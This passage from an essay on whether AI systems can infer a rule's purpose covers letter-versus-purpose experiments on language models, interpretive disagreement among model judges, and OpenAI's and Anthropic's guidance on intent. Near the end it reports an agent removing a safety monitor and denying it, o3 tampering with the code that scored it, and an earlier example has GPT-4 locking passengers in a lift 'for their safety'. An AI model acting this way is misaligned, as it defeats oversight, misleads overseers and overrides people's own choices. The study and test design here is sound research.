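A direct test would start with clear rules and a large set of cases. A panel of people responsible for such rules would judge the cases beforehand. A case would count as evident if nearly all of them would depart from the rule, and as doubtful if they were divided. Each case would have two versions, one with time to consult someone and one without. A machine that always asked would fail in the emergencies, and one that always obeyed would fail wherever the harm was evident. Aquinas leaves unclear what to do when the harm is evident but there is time to ask, so the panel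 would have to rule on that case before anyone could score it.

The machine should also be given two descriptions of each case, one in terms of defenders saved and one in terms of defenders lost. If it opens the gate under one description but not the other, its decision depends on the wording, and it should not treat the harm as evident.

Some cases should include an order that looks harmful only to someone who lacks a fact, like the order to take the middle route. The machine could learn about the hospital by asking or looking around. If it overrode the order without doing either, its confidence would come from missing that fact.

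If one instruction in a thousand is seriously harmful, a machine that is to be right about half the time when it overrules an instruction must wrongly overrule no more than one harmless instruction in a thousand. To be 95% confident that it meets that standard, testers would need to see it handle about 3,000 harmless instructions without wrongly overruling any.

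## Whether language models can supply the purpose that the rule leaves out

A machine can detect that a rule is failing only if it has information about the rule's purpose. As the lava examples showed, inverse reward design can't provide this information for anything absent from training, so someone has to put it into the prior.

Language models are an obvious source for the purpose that a rule leaves out. People often write about why rules exist, in court judgments, complaints to landlords and online arguments about whether a scooter counts as a vehicle. A program that learns to predict such writing also learns to predict the reasons and verdicts in it. Its training text will also include a good deal about lava, the terrain that the designer in the "Inverse Reward Design" example did not foresee.

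Suppose the robot uses a language model to estimate how a designer would value a step on lava, and the model gives a 98% chance of −10 and a 1% chance each of 0 and +10. On the earlier map, the average value of crossing the lava falls from −0.3 to −10, while going round is still worth −0.7, so even a planner that maximises average reward now goes round. Unlike a worst-case planner, it doesn't also need to go round a harmless sheet of newspaper.

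A language model could also suggest possibilities that nobody put on the list. The robot in an earlier example inferred that its designer disliked grass, when she was avoiding a neighbour's window. If asked why someone might take the longer path, a language model could mention the window, and the program could add that to the list.

The language model's mistakes would enter the posterior along with its knowledge. If the designer builds robots that collect lava samples, the model's estimate of 1% is far too low, and a reward she wrote for lava-free maps can't correct it. So the method's success in new situations would depend almost entirely on how well the language model understands rules and the people who make them.

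### Judging by the letter and by the purpose

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take a rule's purpose into account, using short stories in which the wording and the purpose vary independently. In one, a restaurant owner puts up a sign reading "No Dogs Permitted" to stop pets from disturbing customers.

| Visitor | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
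|---|---|---|
| Joe, with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill, with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve, with some colleagues | No | No |

Other stories were about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. People and models rated how strongly they agreed that each character had broken the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7.

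The original stories were already online, so the models might have learned the published answers. The researchers therefore wrote new stories to match, for example replacing the monkey with a squawking parrot. They gave either the old set or the new one to each of 115 people and each of 240 runs of four models, whose training data ended before the new stories were written. The table shows how many points were added to the rating when someone broke the rule's words and when someone defeated its purpose.

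| Effect on the rating | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the words, people | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Breaking the words, four models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Defeating the purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Purpose had more effect on all four models in the new stories than in the old ones, whereas it should have had less if the models had only been repeating published answers. The people also gave the rule's words slightly less weight in the new stories, which the researchers had not predicted. The researchers think both groups responded to some subtle difference between the two sets of stories.

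Nunes and colleagues then gave the stories to four newer, smaller models, changing the instructions and sometimes reversing the rating scale. Wording and purpose both still affected the answers. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at a median of 0.91, and the lowest correlation was 0.78. (The new stories were online by this time, so these results are weaker evidence against memorisation.)

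Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because wording and purpose agree in half the cases. Suppose that people add 3 points to their rating when someone breaks the words of a rule and 2 when someone defeats its purpose. The ratings of a judge who considered only the words would still correlate with theirs at 0.83. Purpose changed the models' ratings even when the wording stayed the same, which is better evidence that the models do not judge by the words alone.

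The models also differed on the cases that matter most for equity, in which someone breaks the words of a rule but not its purpose. In another experiment, which asked for a yes or no, Claude 3 Opus answered that the person had broken the rule in 89% to 98% of these cases, depending on the instructions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54% and 70%.

The instructions in that experiment concerned time. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds and more to its wording when they have to wait fifteen, perhaps because the pause lets them suppress a moral reaction. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it computes, so a model that understands the task should ignore the instruction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did ignore it, while the other two models became more literal about these cases when told to wait. In a later group of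 four models, two shifted as people do and two shifted differently.

The researchers also varied how much five recent models reasoned before answering. This made no clear difference for three of them. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the rule's wording, and the open model GPT-OSS also shifted towards the rule's purpose. Most of these models seem to need little reasoning to take a rule's purpose into account.

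Answers varied less between runs of the same model than between people, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match. On the first set of tests, the typical spread was 1.16 points for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. Repeated runs of one model can't replace a panel of people in deciding whether harm is evident or doubtful, because the model may give the same answer every time to a question that divides people.

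The guide dog is also a slightly awkward example because many countries require restaurants to admit guide dogs. A model that excuses Derek might be relying on this exemption rather than on the owner's reason for putting up the sign. The stories about shoes and vehicles have no such obvious exemption.

The question in the experiments was whether someone broke the rule, which is different from what anyone should do about it. The keeper who withholds the sword breaks the law on deposits as written, but Aquinas thinks he is right to withhold it. Similarly, a model could say that Derek broke the rule and still decide to seat him.

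### Finding a purpose that nobody stated

All these stories include the purpose, so they test whether a model uses a purpose it is given. In Lavaland, and often in law, the machine would have to infer the purpose.

The rule about shoes shows why this is harder. A householder might ban shoes to keep the floor clean or because footsteps disturb the people downstairs.

| Visitor | If the rule is about a clean floor | If the rule is about noise |
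|---|---|---|
| Wearing brand-new, hard-soled shoes | Let him in | Ask him to take them off |
| Barefoot, with muddy feet | Ask him to wash first | Let him in |

Taken literally, "no shoes" would keep out the first visitor and admit the second, whichever purpose the rule has. A machine given only those words must guess the purpose, and most people would guess cleanliness.

A language model can use clues in the wording that the 2017 method ignores. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that the rule is about cleanliness and a 20% probability that it is about noise, and the notice reads "no shoes after 10 p.m." If 60% of notices about noise mention a time but only 2% of notices about cleanliness do, the probability that this one is about noise rises to 88%.

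Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden contract terms comes closer to testing this ability. The models did best on commercially normal terms, so a model should be most useful when an ordinary lawgiver meets an unusual case, as in the examples of the sword and the gate.

### Models that read the same rule differently

Models can also produce different interpretations of the same rule. This matters in Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and then a model picks which of two answers better follows a principle. Later training uses these choices, so the model's reading of a principle can affect how the finished model behaves.

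He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often language models disagree when applying the same rule. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, which are no longer its current ones. Five openly available models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about equal treatment and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85% of conversations.

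The researchers scored disagreement by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that active inverse reward design uses to choose its questions. The score is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, telling every judge to interpret the rule in the same way. They tried twelve ways of interpreting it, all based on legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges received no such instruction. Many of the instructions improved agreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

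By default, the models usually interpreted the rules broadly. They interpreted a few more narrowly, including one against toxicity and one against offending non-western traditions.

He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five disputed rules. To measure the effect, they gave one judge model each of the twelve interpretive instructions in turn and compared its verdicts.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
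|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and reputation | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

One dissent among twelve verdicts scores 0.41, so disagreement about threats to humanity fell from the equivalent of one dissent in every conversation to one in about every twelve conversations.

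The rewritten rule on torture is clearer partly because it requires less. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe meets a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't promote it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions in the table saw no substantial change in meaning. But someone who wrote the original rule because she wanted the model to speak up against cruelty would no longer get what she asked for.

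Interpreters can agree on a wrong reading. If five waiters all turn away the guide dog, their disagreement score is 0. If three of the five admit it, the score is 0.97, even though most of them have understood the sign. He and colleagues acknowledge that making judgements more consistent doesn't guarantee that they match the rulemaker's intent. Telling every model to read broadly could produce agreement on a purpose that the rulemaker never had.

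A broad reading can also do harm when the purpose is roughly right. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The First Law is meant to protect people, but the model acted on one passenger's report and didn't give the couple a choice.

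### Models as judges

Several people have compared machines that apply written principles to judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues in general terms that language models are more like judges than like judges' assistants. A judge extends patterns in statutes and past decisions to a new case, and a model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. When the patterns support several answers equally well, a judge chooses on grounds of justice, equity or policy, and developers try to give models values that let them make such choices too.

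Caputo pairs two theories of law with two ways of training models. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should decide by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, and Caputo compares this view to Constitutional AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as analogy from case to case, often without agreement on a general theory. Caputo compares this to case-based reasoning in AI, in which a model draws on a collection of decided examples. Equity seems to need both, because Aquinas's subject judges a single case by a principle higher than the rule.

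Caputo also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules for the future are hard to make because of our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". Inverse reward design deals only with the first, since it assumes that the designer has a definite intended reward. On Hart's view, she may have no settled aim about lava until the question comes up. If so, a language model that supplied her purpose would be deciding it for her, however plausible its suggestion.

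A judge who does this has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. He and colleagues point out that model training has no such appeal process. They add that the makers of AI constitutions leave no record like the debates and reports that help courts work out what a legislature meant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about intent

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in cases that people's instructions don't cover. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, much as inverse reward design treats the specified reward as evidence of what the designer intended. The company describes faithfulness to intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters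 to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage that describes two mistakes a model can make. It can follow instructions only to the letter, which lets people down in situations they hadn't foreseen, where a capable model could help most. It can also decide by itself what a person "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with its own. The passage allows OpenAI's models to point out something a person might regret, but they should not treat a prediction of what the person would decide on reflection as a decision already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including the Spec itself.

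Aristotle's judge acts on his prediction of how the legislator would have ruled. OpenAI wants the model to check its prediction with the person, which is closer to Aquinas's advice to consult those in charge in doubtful cases. This works as long as the person is there to answer, but a guard with no time to send a messenger has to rely on his own prediction.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports an example from the Spec that shows the approach in an easy case. A user once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and now he asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait before deciding, because ordering the cake without asking would ignore his earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight. The case is easy because the user made the rule himself and can say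 whether it applies.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences that a model infers from context, such as old conversations, may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Cicero's advocate for the letter would support this rule, but it still lets a model consider what an explicit instruction was meant to achieve. The model should ask when a mistake would be serious. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

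In March 2026, OpenAI said that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So its models are supposed to work out what people intend, within limits the company sets, rather than test each instruction against the common good as Aquinas would.

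Those limits give outsiders some protection. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission before its work affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. The October revision moved this principle to a level that users can override, so the tannery owner could in theory permit the model to pour waste into the river. Other limits, such as those on breaking the law, would presumably still stop the model.

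The aims behind such a document also matter if a model uses them to fill gaps. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed three: to give developers and users capable models, to prevent serious harm, and to protect its own "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. Aquinas would have questioned the third, because it serves the lawgiver rather than the community. A model that relied on it in an unclear case might sometimes favour the company over the user.

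Anthropic's approach depends more on the model's judgement. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude that gives reasons for much of what it asks, unlike its earlier list of principles. Where the text needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text and the company's explanations and broader intentions. This is close to what Dworkin asked of judges. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec, which he thinks still consists of principles and rules of action.

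His main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, which several principles support at once, so they teach little about hard cases. Tests of whether models follow the Spec, such as the suite that *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes, could have the same problem. A model could pass every easy example and still fail in a hard case like the one at the gate.

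### Whether knowing a purpose makes a model act on it

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before it revised the Spec, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The purpose of a safety monitor is clear, and the denial suggests but doesn't prove that the agent could tell its overseers would object.

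Clearer evidence came in 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 cheating on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its performance. When the testers asked o3 whether the user wanted this, its answer was no. These newer models can cheat on a test even when they can describe its purpose, whereas the program steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept that the point of a race is to finish.

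In inverse reward design, the planner acts on the rewards that the program infers, so learning the purpose changes what the machine does. A language model is not guaranteed to act on the purposes it learns to describe. It learns to describe them by predicting text, and later training may reward it for passing tests by any means that works. Its training text also describes tax dodges and other loopholes, and what it learns there can help it both identify a rule's purpose and get around the rule.

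Some models may fail only because nothing prompts them to consider the rule's purpose. The agents in *AM-Bench* stayed within unstated limits in under 5% of runs, but they might have identified many of those limits if asked. A reminder could fix that kind of failure, while a model that identifies the purpose but disregards it needs different training.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to tell the two apart. In a small sample that Nunes and colleagues read, the models tended to reason from a rule's words even where someone had defeated the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, and few mentioned the purpose at all. Yet purpose clearly affected the models' answers. A model might also write well about purpose and then act on something else.

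A better test would keep the rule and the visitor the same and change only the purpose. Suppose an agent that controls the door of a flat is given the rule "no shoes". In half the runs it learns that the householder wants a clean floor, and in the other half that footsteps disturb the people downstairs. A visitor arrives in brand-new, hard-soled shoes. An agent that acts on the purpose will let him in under the first explanation and stop him under the second. If it lets him in 90% of the time under the first and 20% under the second, changing the purpose has changed the admission rate by 70 percentage points. If the rates are 50% and 45%, the purpose has had little or no effect, even if the agent can explain it perfectly afterwards.

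Versions of the test could separate the possible causes of failure.

| Version | What it would mean if the purpose changed behaviour much less here |
|---|---|
| The instruction states the purpose | The agent understands the purpose but doesn't act on it |
| The agent must find the purpose in the householder's old messages | It doesn't look for a purpose, or can't recognise one |
| The instruction states the purpose, but the agent scores a point for every visitor in shoes it turns away | The score matters more to it than the purpose |

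The first version would support that conclusion only if the testers checked that the agent can state the purpose. They should usually ask after it has acted, because asking earlier might remind it. In some runs they could ask first. If that alone makes the agent act on the purpose, it failed earlier because it wasn't attending to the purpose.

The agent would also have to treat the visitor as real, even if it doubted that he was. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now requires its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, because otherwise nobody could measure how safe the models are. If a model admitted the right visitors only when it suspected an experiment, it would pass this test but still let real visitors muddy the householder's floor.
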